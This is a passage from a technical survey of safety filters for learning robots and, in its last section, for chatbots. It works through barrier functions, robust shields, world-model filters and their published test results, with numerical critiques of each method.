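If the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the limit at $h=0.5$ becomes $u\ge 1$, so the robot must back away at 1 metre per second or faster. If it has a wall behind it, or a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, no action satisfies the condition and the program has no solution. *Physical AI* (2026) lists three requirements beyond correct optimisation: fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Old data can do as much harm as an unexpected push. If the robot is approaching the person at 0.5 metres per second and its reading is 0.2 seconds old, it is 10 centimetres closer than the filter's calculation assumes.

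Real robots also cannot change speed instantly. If the command sets the acceleration, it has no immediate effect on $\dot h$, so the filter cannot use it to meet the simple condition. Engineers then apply the rule twice, defining $\psi=\dot h+h$ and requiring $\dot\psi\ge-\psi$. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the person and closing at 0.5 metres per second, $\psi$ is zero, and the robot must brake by at least 0.5 metres per second squared to meet the new condition.

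Ames and colleagues describe another way to construct $h$ for machines with limited brakes. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin the robot would have if it started the manoeuvre now. For the car, this is the gap minus the stopping distance. If the manoeuvre is the best one available, $h$ equals the value $V$ from reachability analysis.

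### Chriat and Sun's filter, step by step

Chriat and Sun combine a barrier function with the Wasserstein balls of the previous section. In their model, the disturbance adds directly to the motion, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+\omega$, and the designers have an estimated distribution $p_0$ for $\omega$. The barrier condition requires the quantity

$$H(x,u,\omega)=\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u+\omega\big)+\kappa\,h(x)$$

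to be at least zero, where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$ and $\kappa$ plays the role of $\alpha$. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $p_0$, and require the average of $H$ to be at least zero under every distribution in the ball.
2. Replace the search over distributions with a search over disturbances. For each sample $\omega_0$ from $p_0$, find the worst $\omega$ within a fixed distance of it, and require the average of these worst values to be at least zero.
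3. To avoid solving one optimisation inside another, filter the policy's action with an ordinary quadratic program that uses the average of $H$ over the samples.
4. After each training episode, calculate how a small change in the disturbance would have changed the filter's corrections, and how those changes would have affected the total reward. Move $\omega$ in the direction that lowers the reward.
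5. If $\omega$ has moved too far from the mean of the samples, pull it back to the edge of the permitted region. With a mean of $-0.2$ and a radius of 0.1, for example, a proposed $\omega$ of $-0.45$ becomes $-0.3$.

The policy trains at the same time, on the rewards from the filtered actions. Step 4 uses *differentiable convex programming*, which calculates how the solution of an optimisation problem changes when its inputs change.

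### Checking the reformulation

Chriat and Sun describe the second step as equivalent to the first. For their barrier condition, this is correct if the two radii match and nothing else limits the disturbance. $H$ depends linearly on $\omega$, so only the average shift matters, and the adversary gains nothing by concentrating the shift on a few samples. The worst average is simply

$$H(x,u,\bar\omega)-\rho\,\|\nabla h(x)\|,$$

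where $\bar\omega$ is the mean of the samples and the size of the gradient is measured in the norm that corresponds to the chosen distance. In the 1-metre example, a mean of $-0.2$ and a radius of 0.1 give the allowance of 0.3. The designers could add this margin to the quadratic program directly and skip the search for the worst disturbance.

The two steps are not equivalent in general. With the 1,000 recorded pedestrians and the one-metre gap, the adversary raised the collision probability from 0.001 to 0.011 by using its whole budget on 1 per cent of them. The second step limits how far each pedestrian can move. If that limit is below half a metre, nobody new collides and the probability stays at 0.001. At half a metre, all 99 people who had stepped halfway collide and the probability rises to 0.1. No value of the limit gives 0.011. Chriat and Sun write that their framework is also compatible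 with limits on the probability of a violation, but with those probability limits, this reformulation could badly underestimate the risk.

The paper squares the distance when it sets the limit in step 2 but not when it pulls $\omega$ back in step 5. An engineer who used a limit of 0.1 in both steps would therefore get a radius of about 0.32 in step 2 and 0.1 in step 5.

### Searching for danger by lowering the reward

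The search in step 4 makes sense because a more dangerous disturbance forces the filter to make larger corrections, which usually reduce the robot's reward. If the robot has to deliver a parcel to the person in the example, a stronger push makes the filter slow the robot down, so the delivery takes longer and the search correctly moves towards stronger pushes.

But a correction can also increase the reward. Early in training, for example, the policy might drive towards the person when its destination lies the other way. Correcting this increases the reward, so the search moves towards weaker pushes. When the filter makes no corrections, a small change in the disturbance usually changes nothing, so the search has no direction to follow. The search also keeps a single $\omega$ for the whole episode, although the most dangerous direction changes as a robot drives around an obstacle.

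A more basic gap in the published algorithm is that its filter uses samples from the original distribution $p_0$, and no line feeds the updated $\omega$ back into the filter. Chriat and Sun presumably meant to do this, since the search is meant to prepare the system for the worst case. As written, the algorithm would account only for the mean disturbance of $-0.2$ in the example. The robot could then approach at 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.2 from $h=0.5$.

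Even a correct implementation limits only an average over disturbances. Suppose four people in five stand still and the fifth walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The mean disturbance is again $-0.3$, so the filter uses the same allowance as before. If the robot starts from $h=0.5$ and approaches as fast as the filter allows, the fifth person reaches it in about 2.1 seconds, even though the robot is backing away by then. Averaging is reasonable for gusts of wind that change many times a second and largely cancel out, but a person who walks towards the robot usually keeps walking.

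### Three simulated vehicles

Chriat and Sun tested the method on two versions of a simple car, one controlled by speed and one by acceleration, and on a quadcopter that had to land inside a cone-shaped approach path. In each test, they compared it with a policy trained without accounting for the disturbances. In the speed-controlled test, the ordinary policy clipped an obstacle while trying to steer around it, while theirs learned to keep a wide margin. The results were similar for the acceleration-controlled car, and the quadcopter stayed within its cone.

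The evidence consists of example trajectories and reward curves from three training runs for each of the two cars. Chriat and Sun do not report how often either policy broke the safety limit. By the rule of three, even 100 clean runs would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, and a few trajectories rule out much less. The comparison does not include a filter with a simple fixed margin, so it cannot separate the benefit of the Wasserstein ball from that of allowing for disturbances at all. Chriat and Sun also do not report what happens when disturbances fall outside the ball, the drastic uncertainty that motivated their paper.

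### A tested way back

Two filters from 2026 come with better evidence. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe forever. The filter learns how the system moves with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. It then checks each action:

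1. Predict the next state if the robot takes the policy's action.
2. Predict the following steps, up to a fixed horizon, if the backup controller takes over.
3. Around each prediction, draw a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99.99 per cent.
4. Allow the action if every region is free of failures and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe region. Otherwise, use the backup controller.

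The robot leaves its safe region only when it has a predicted way back. If the filter rejects the next action, the robot can still follow the route it found one step earlier. The risks add up, so limiting the risk to one in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of safety over 1,000 steps.

Goodall tested the filter on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. This table gives the average return and the share of safe behaviour at the end of training for five of the tasks. CPO and PPO-Lag are two of the algorithms from the diabetes benchmark.

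| Task | Recovery filter | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7; 100% safe | 152.0; 98.0% safe | 171.0; 81.1% safe |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3; 100% safe | −30.4; 99.5% safe | 73.2; 88.4% safe |
| Steer around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9; 100% safe | 15.3; 93.9% safe | 34.2; 0% safe |
| Reach a target under a speed limit | 23.0; 100% safe | 22.9; 97.4% safe | 22.9; 0% safe |
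| Hop on one leg | 1,000; 100% safe | 1,005; 97.6% safe | 624; 0% safe |

The recovery filter had no measured violations on any of the ten tasks by the end of training. CPO achieved this on two tasks and PPO-Lag on one. The comparison favours the filter, as Goodall acknowledges, because the other algorithms had no backup controller to start from. Enforcing safety also sometimes severely limited what the policy achieved. In the pole task, the filter's policy earned about a fifth of CPO's return. In the hopping task, the filter overrode the policy at every step, so the score of 1,000 came entirely from the backup controller.

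Violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate, so the guarantee would not protect people around a robot that started learning on the street. The proof also assumes that the prediction errors closely follow a bell curve. In one of the obstacle tasks, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed Goodall's statistical test of this assumption. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small deviation can cause a failure, but small deviations can matter when the limit is one in 10,000.

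The main difficulty for a robot among people is that the filter requires the motion of obstacles to be known. Goodall leaves obstacles with unknown motion to future work, and pedestrians are such obstacles.

### A budget of risk

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers systems with finitely many states, and it can include other moving agents if the sampled transitions include their moves. The shield starts each run with a budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. It allows a choice only if the expected budget needed afterwards, under the worst transition probabilities in the set, is no more than the remaining budget.

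Suppose a robot at a kerb has a risk budget of 0.01. If it sets off and finds its way blocked, its risk of failure is at least 0.1, however well it then acts. If the way is clear, the risk is zero. In 100 recorded crossings, the way was blocked five times. An ordinary shield would multiply 0.05 by 0.1, get 0.005 and let the robot go. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a blocked way extends to about 0.113, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.0113, so the robust shield makes the robot wait. After 1,000 crossings with 50 blocked, the interval extends only to about 0.065, and the robust shield lets the robot cross. A shield with thousands of uncertain probabilities needs a wider interval for each, because all the intervals must hold at once.

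Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe in every world in the uncertainty set. They also prove that if the shield's risk calculation is exact and it has all the information relevant to the choice, it does not rule out any safe policy, so it is no more cautious than the uncertainty set requires.

The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, using up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. It met the required safety level in all of them. A shield built from single estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level when data were limited. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the set so wide that no policy met the requirement, so the researchers could not build a robust shield.

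Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, so the case for the shield rests mainly on the proof. The proof needs an assumption about events that never appeared in the data. No number of samples can show that an event is impossible, so the designers must either list the possible transitions in advance or assume that each has at least some minimum probability. If a child running into the road is less likely than that minimum, the event may be missing from the model, and then the guarantee does not cover it.

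### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Neither of these shields has been near a person, but Oh and colleagues tested a filter with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. The failure set contained leaving the track and touching another car. The state had 133 variables, far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate $V$ by reinforcement learning, which took more than three weeks. A related function, $Q(x,u)$, gives the value of taking action $u$ first and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The filter finds the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

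$$Q(x,u)\ge\gamma\,V(x).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, for instance, no single step can use up more than a tenth of the remaining margin. This is a barrier condition with $V$ in place of $h$, and Oh and colleagues prove that the exact $V$ is always a barrier function.

One group of drivers used this filter, another used a last-resort filter that took over completely when $V$ reached zero, and a third had no help. The barrier filter reduced failures almost to zero, significantly below the rate for unassisted drivers. The difference in failures between the two filters was not statistically significant. The barrier filter intervened during 30 per cent of the driving time, compared with 20 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its corrections were about 40 per cent smaller on average, and drivers felt more in control.

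The network only approximates $V$, and the researchers did not verify it, so the near-zero failure rate is a measurement and not a guarantee. They measured it on one track in ideal weather. The drivers were supervisors in the sense used earlier, since they could see and respond to what the filter did, so the study provides little evidence about bystanders.

The results are weaker for collisions than for failures overall. The barrier filter did not significantly reduce collisions compared with either of the other groups. Oh and colleagues suggest that one reason is that they trained the filter with an opponent that drove normally instead of one that tried to cause a crash. They did this deliberately, because an opponent that might do anything could swerve into any car beside it, and a filter that guarded against that would have to forbid overtaking. A delivery robot on a narrow pavement has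 the same problem if its set includes people who might lunge at it.

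## How much uncertainty should the guarantee allow for?

Robust training and safety filters both require designers to choose the uncertainty set. It must be large enough to protect people but small enough to let the robot move.

Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and its software takes 0.2 seconds to react. Someone 1.5 metres ahead might come towards it at up to $w$ metres per second. To stop before contact, the robot must keep its speed $v$ low enough that

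$$0.2(v+w)+\frac{v^2}{4}+\frac{wv}{2}\le 1.5.$$

The terms on the left are the distance the robot and the person cover before the brakes act, the robot's braking distance, and the distance the person covers while the robot brakes.

| Fastest approach in the uncertainty set | Robot's speed limit at 1.5 metres |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 2.1 m/s |
| 1 m/s (walking) | 1.3 m/s |
| 3 m/s (running) | 0.5 m/s |
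| 5 m/s (child on a scooter) | 0.2 m/s |
| 7.5 m/s (sprinting) | 0 m/s |

If the designers include runners but not scooters, the robot may pass people at half a metre per second. A child who then approaches on a scooter at 5 metres per second will reach the robot before it can stop, because it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres to stop in time. The filter gives no warning that its guarantee no longer holds, because it checks only for the dangers the designers included. If they include sprinters too, the robot has to stand still whenever anybody is within 1.5 metres.

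### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planning software classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

Trautman and Krause argue that robots freeze because people crowd the floor, and that vague forecasts have little to do with it. Trautman's doctoral thesis supports this with a proof. Even if the software knows exactly where everybody will walk, each person's path takes up part of the floor, and the robot has to find a way through what is left. As more people crowd onto the same floor, the best remaining path gets longer or involves more collisions. Uncertainty only enlarges the area that people might occupy. For example, if a pedestrian might drift sideways by half a metre every second, then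 four seconds from now that pedestrian could be anywhere on a pavement four metres wide. Other researchers had therefore tried to sharpen the forecasts. Better forecasts let the robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd, but it still freezes when the crowd gets dense enough.

The error lies in assuming that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. Three friends walking abreast may leave no gap wide enough for a robot, but they will usually move apart when they see something coming. Trautman and Krause therefore forecast the robot and the people together. If $f_R$ is the robot's path and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the paths of the people, the joint forecast is

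$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\ \propto\ \psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p(f_R)\,p(f_1)\cdots p(f_n).$$

Each $p$ on the right forecasts one path as if nobody else were there. The factor $\psi$ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two come close at the same moment. The software finds the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. A combination in which the robot edges forward and the friends move apart can now be more probable than one in which the robot waits.

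Trautman rejects the cruder remedy of assuming that everyone gives way, because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. With the joint forecast, evidence that somebody is not making room gradually outweighs the expectation that they will, and the robot steers around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to travel six metres through the crowd, and they completed 488 runs with several planners. According to the 2015 journal version, a planner that expected no cooperation from people behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. This is probably because a robot that stops or swerves in a moving crowd gets in people's way. The best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of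 nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

The remedy in effect shrinks the uncertainty set, because it gives little weight to worlds where nobody makes room. But people can make room only for a robot they notice. The first version of the cafeteria robot, with a camera and a laptop on top, was nearly invisible in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers built it up to the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres for emergency stops, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd. The robot still needs to be able to avoid a blind pedestrian, or someone reading a phone, without their help.

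### The price of a stricter filter

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how overcautious a safety filter is by counting the safe actions it blocks. They study filters that work from a *latent*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images and other sensor readings. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter cannot distinguish them and has to block the same actions in both.

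Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions into cells, each holding similar latents and similar actions. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also holds an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every recorded unsafe one. For example, if 40 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the filter must refuse those 40.

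In their test, a simulated ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, and it braked whenever the filter rejected an action. The researchers compared three latents and calibrated each filter to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Reachable goals reached | Episodes ending in contact |
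|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| The planner's, with safety labels added in training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

With no filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 48 per cent of episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block.

The planner's latent representation had lost all information about the block, although the camera images showed it. Its filter still met the 2 per cent limit, because most unsafe actions involved walls. The filter was so cautious that it stopped the ball short of most goals, yet it let through 15 per cent of the unsafe actions involving the block.

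When the filter used the planner's latent, cutting the share of unsafe actions it accepted from 2 to 0.2 per cent raised the share of safe actions it refused from 30 to 67 per cent. With a separate latent, the same cut raised refusals of safe actions only from 16 to 28 per cent. Designers who find a guarantee too restrictive may therefore gain more from helping the filter tell situations apart than from shrinking the uncertainty set.

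The filter with the separate latent allowed the most contacts of the three, partly because the other two more often stopped the ball before it could hit anything. The results come from a single simulated maze, and the 2 per cent limit applies to the random actions in the recordings, which differ from those a planner chooses.

### A drone and a fan

A system can also estimate its uncertainty set from its own measurements and keep checking whether the set still fits. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues did this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) with a four-rotor drone learning to fly up and down close to the floor. Its filter used reachability analysis with a simple model of flight, and the uncertainty set had to cover everything the model left out. A Gaussian process used flight data to estimate the acceleration that the model missed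 at each height and speed. The set was the range that should contain this acceleration with 95 per cent probability.

Recalculating the safe set can take minutes, which is too long if the air suddenly changes. After each measurement, the software therefore also updates the probability that the current disturbance lies inside the range. Suppose the range is plus or minus 2 metres per second squared. If new measurements move the central estimate from 0 to 1.5, the probability falls from 95 per cent to about 69 per cent, and if they move it to 2, it falls to 50 per cent. When the probability is below a chosen threshold, the filter takes over, even if the drone is still well inside its safe set. The confidence-aware forecasts of pedestrians described earlier apply a similar idea to people.

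The check matters even when the weather doesn't change. In one flight, the first Gaussian process had only ten seconds of data, and its range of disturbances was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of that range, and the filter kept it away from the floor until 20 seconds of data gave a better estimate.

In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor after about 45 seconds. It blew across the drone's path, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the drone retreated and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

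The fan was a forgiving test because it disturbed the drone gradually and left calm air above to retreat to. The measurements revealed the mismatch before the drone was in trouble. The theorem behind the version Fisac and colleagues flew guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safe action will maintain or increase the safety margin at that moment. They warn that acting too late can bring a "complete loss of guarantees".

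The designers still have to choose how cautious to be. A threshold close to 95 per cent makes the filter intervene over minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the drone fly further relying on a model that may be wrong.

### One policy for every sampled model

For more complicated machines, the worst case within a range of models is usually too hard to compute. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of complete models of how the machine moves. They accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a tightened limit in every model. As the machine collects data, they adjust the models to fit it, which gives the policy more freedom.

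The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. If each sample has probability $q$ of being close enough, the probability that none of the $M$ samples is close enough is $(1-q)^M$, the same formula as for a clean test record. For 95 per cent confidence that at least one is, $M$ must be about $3/q$, or 3,000 models if one in a thousand is close enough.

"Close enough" turns out to be very demanding. The cost limit has to be tightened by

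$$\zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest error of the close model, $n$ the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise. With one state variable, 100 steps and a maximum cost of 1, tightening the limit by only 0.1 requires a model whose error is at most a hundred-thousandth of the noise. Random samples will almost never come that close. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case requirement can be very large, and found that far fewer samples worked in practice.

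In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it. A neural-network version was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. After initial training on recorded drives, the car improved while keeping its collision cost within the limit. The proof covers the Gaussian process version, not the one on the car. It also guarantees a limit only on the average cost per episode, and somebody has to reset the machine after each episode.

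Vignola and colleagues state that safe learning without prior knowledge is "generally ill-posed". Their proof assumes that at least one policy is safe in every model the designers initially consider possible. If that set of models is so wide that no policy is safe in all of them, the machine cannot safely collect the data that would narrow the set.

### When the model predicts an escape

Nobody can easily write equations for whether sweets will spill from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter on a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene will change after each action. The filter works as follows:

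1. The world model compresses the camera images into a latent and predicts the next latent for a proposed action.
2. A classifier, trained on labelled images, marks the latents that show a failure, such as spilled sweets.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible.
4. When that margin falls below a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

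In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. The filter cut failures from 36 to 20 per cent of 50 trials. The reported rates for a test with a real arm and a bag of sweets imply that a badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it.

The calculation resembles the reachability analysis of the previous section, but without an adversary. The filter averages over the predictions of one learned model, with no set of alternative models in case that one is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues accept that any assurance holds only in the robot's "representation of the world". When they trained a simulated car's world model on data without any right turns, the filter wrongly classed states as unsafe when turning right was the car's only escape.

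*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) showed that missing data can also make the filter too optimistic. A simulated car had to avoid a danger zone that it had never entered in the training data. When the world model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it produced an image of the car in a safe place outside the zone. A filter that relies on such a prediction can fail to stop the car.

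To address this, they train several networks to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, using 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
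| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| World model and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| World model and a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

With the cruder measure, ordinary randomness also makes the arm more cautious. That measure prevented slightly more failures, but the arm ran out of time more than three times as often.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold for disagreement. In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43 per cent of unsafe states. When it was lowered by the same amount, the filter still recognised 85 per cent of safe states, so in this case it was much better to set the threshold too low than too high.

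Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in such situations, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, because the recordings contain no unfamiliar situations.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Several networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Another recent filter, which checks whether its own safety estimates are consistent from step to step, also failed to react in time. Its estimates came from the faulty world model, so they could be consistent and still wrong.

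Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with the camera images that follow. The filter finds the most dangerous latent within a set radius of the predicted one and bases its decision on it. When predictions miss by more than the radius, the radius grows. In the slippery zone, the prediction error immediately rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The researchers also ran 480 tests that replayed recorded actions on a real robot arm, which used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model camera images ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. In a separate simulation, where the arm chose its own actions, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures under altered conditions but often left the arm stuck. The arm completed the task most often with Cao and Bansal's filter.

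Cao and Bansal's theorem only weakly limits how often errors exceed the radius. With the settings used for the real arm and a run of 100 steps, it gives a 75 per cent probability that errors exceed it on no more than 62 per cent of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make that false. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

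### Surprises that nobody can bound

All these methods use existing knowledge to decide how large a new surprise can be. Fisac and colleagues estimate their range from earlier flights, Vignola and colleagues start from a set of models that somebody chose, and even Cao and Bansal's growing radius has a ceiling set by calibration runs. Designers cannot say how far an unforeseen event might depart from their model, because to do so they would have to foresee it. Better mathematics will not remove this problem, so designers can only make people's safety depend less on any such bound.

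One way is to detect that something is wrong and switch to a fallback, as the drone did. This works only if the system can detect the problem and complete the fallback before the accident happens. Cao and Bansal's radius can need five misses in a row to grow from its initial setting to its maximum, which takes a third of a second at the arm's 15 steps per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres in that time, and with the brakes from the previous section's example, it would need another 10 metres to stop. If a pedestrian were 12 metres ahead, the car would avoid them by braking immediately but hit them if it first waited for the radius to grow.

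Forecasting the change could save that time. The method in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) estimates conditions such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers, predicts how they will change over the next few drives, and adjusts the safety constraints in advance. This substantially reduced collisions in simulated driving. But the method relies on conditions following a pattern, so it might predict rush-hour traffic but not the traffic from a street's first festival.

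A company can instead restrict the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway trips. That works well when someone can recognise the boundary before the machine crosses it, for example from a map or a weather forecast. Nobody can check before a trip whether pedestrians will behave as they did in the company's recordings, so a restriction based on that condition works badly. Seo and colleagues assume that their robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears afterwards. An operator can check the starting state but cannot guarantee that nothing will change. Even a well-chosen domain needs a fallback, because conditions can move outside it during operation, as they did when the fan came on during the drone's flight.

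The fallback can rely on less of the model than normal operation does. Braking requires grip and working brakes, but no forecast of where a pedestrian wants to go. However, the robot still has to leave enough room to use the fallback. The table at the start of this section assumes braking begins as soon as possible, and the robot's speed limit still falls as the set widens.

Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A drone cannot stop in the air without power, and if software stops giving insulin, the patient's glucose rises. The Cruise car's fallback after a collision was to pull over, and it dragged the pedestrian as it did so. Braking worked as a fallback in Mootz and colleagues' maze only because a stationary ball was safe there.

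In Tallinn, stopping on the crossing would have left a robot in the path of the bus, and moving more slowly would have kept it there longer. Before such a robot leaves the kerb, its filter therefore has to check that the robot can clear the whole crossing under every condition in the filter's set, including a misread signal.

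## Does the argument extend to chatbots and more capable AI?

A delivery robot's safety filter works with distances and speeds, but a chatbot has neither and usually does harm only through what somebody does after reading its answer. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that the mathematics of safety filters still applies. They treat a conversation as a system that the user and the AI steer together, and ask whether the AI can keep it out of a set of failure states whatever the user does next.

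### Needs and preferences

Bajcsy and Fisac separate what people value from what they need. Values belong in the reward, where more of one good thing can make up for less of another. Needs are constraints, and safety means "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". For example, an assistant that books travel can reasonably choose a longer journey to get a cheaper ticket, but it cannot make up for bankrupting one customer by finding good hotels for the next thousand.

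The failure set therefore contains states in which a person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. These states are much harder to specify than contact between a robot and a pedestrian. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources of information for specifying them. Designers can write rules, and the AI may already have learned common sense from its training data. Users can state a need, such as a severe allergy, and the AI might infer other needs from their behaviour, for example by noticing that a topic distresses somebody.

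To illustrate common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a user whose parents are out follows an AI's instructions to put popcorn kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. When they asked whether the user might have come to harm, its answer was that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, steam could build up under the plate and four minutes might be too long. They call this kind of evidence anecdotal. It is also easier to find a hazard when asked about one than to avoid it while giving advice.

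### The child and the metal bowl

In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot could tell the child to take a bowl. That sentence is harmless in itself, so a filter that checks only the text would let it through. But the child might choose a metal bowl, put it in the microwave and start a fire. To prevent this, the chatbot has to act before anything has gone wrong, like a car approaching stopped traffic. It can do so by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

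Each message from a chatbot changes what the user believes and does, and the user's reply changes the chatbot's next message. Bajcsy and Fisac represent all the AI's information about this loop by an internal state $z$, such as the list of numbers a language model computes from the conversation so far. The next $z$ depends on the current one, the AI's action, the user's action and any new observation of the outside world.

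Designers also choose a bound on behaviour, the set of user actions that the AI must be prepared for in each state. It can include everything a person could possibly do or leave out actions that the designers consider unreasonable. The safe set is then

$$\Omega^*=\{z_0:\ \exists\,\pi^{\text{AI}}\ \ \forall\,\pi^{\text{H}}\ \ \forall\,\tau\ge 0,\ \ z_\tau\notin F\}.$$

A starting state $z_0$ is safe if the AI has a strategy $\pi^{\text{AI}}$ that keeps the conversation out of the failure set $F$ at every later time $\tau$, for every user strategy $\pi^{\text{H}}$ within the bound. The AI's strategy comes first in this definition, so the same strategy has to work for every user. If "for every user" came first, a state would count as safe when one strategy worked for children and another for trained cooks, even if the AI could not tell who was typing. The single strategy can still adapt, for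 instance by asking what the bowl is made of.

Finding this set is a game between the AI and an imaginary worst-case user. With $\ell(z)$ as the margin to the failure set, negative inside it, the value of a state is

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{H}}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z_t),$$

and the safe set contains the states where $V$ is at least zero. This is the reachability game for physical systems, with a user in place of the disturbance.

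An AI that always played this game would be safe but of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac put the safe strategy in a filter. The ordinary model proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether a fallback policy could still keep the user safe afterwards. If not, the filter substitutes an action that passes the check. They prove that if the monitor finds the fallback safe at the start, the filtered AI never enters the failure set, whatever the ordinary model proposes and whatever the user does within the bound. Like Goodall's recovery filter, this filter permits only actions that lead to states where the fallback still works.

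A company could replace the ordinary model and keep the proof, as with a robot's filter. The proof also covers users who react to what the AI tells them, as long as they stay within the bound.

### What the theorem leaves out

The set $F$ in the theorem contains the states that the AI *classifies* as possible failures. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that these can differ from the states that are actually harmful, and give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the user. Their proposed filter also relies on the internal state of the model it guards. If that model has discarded relevant information, as the planner did with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter cannot use that information.

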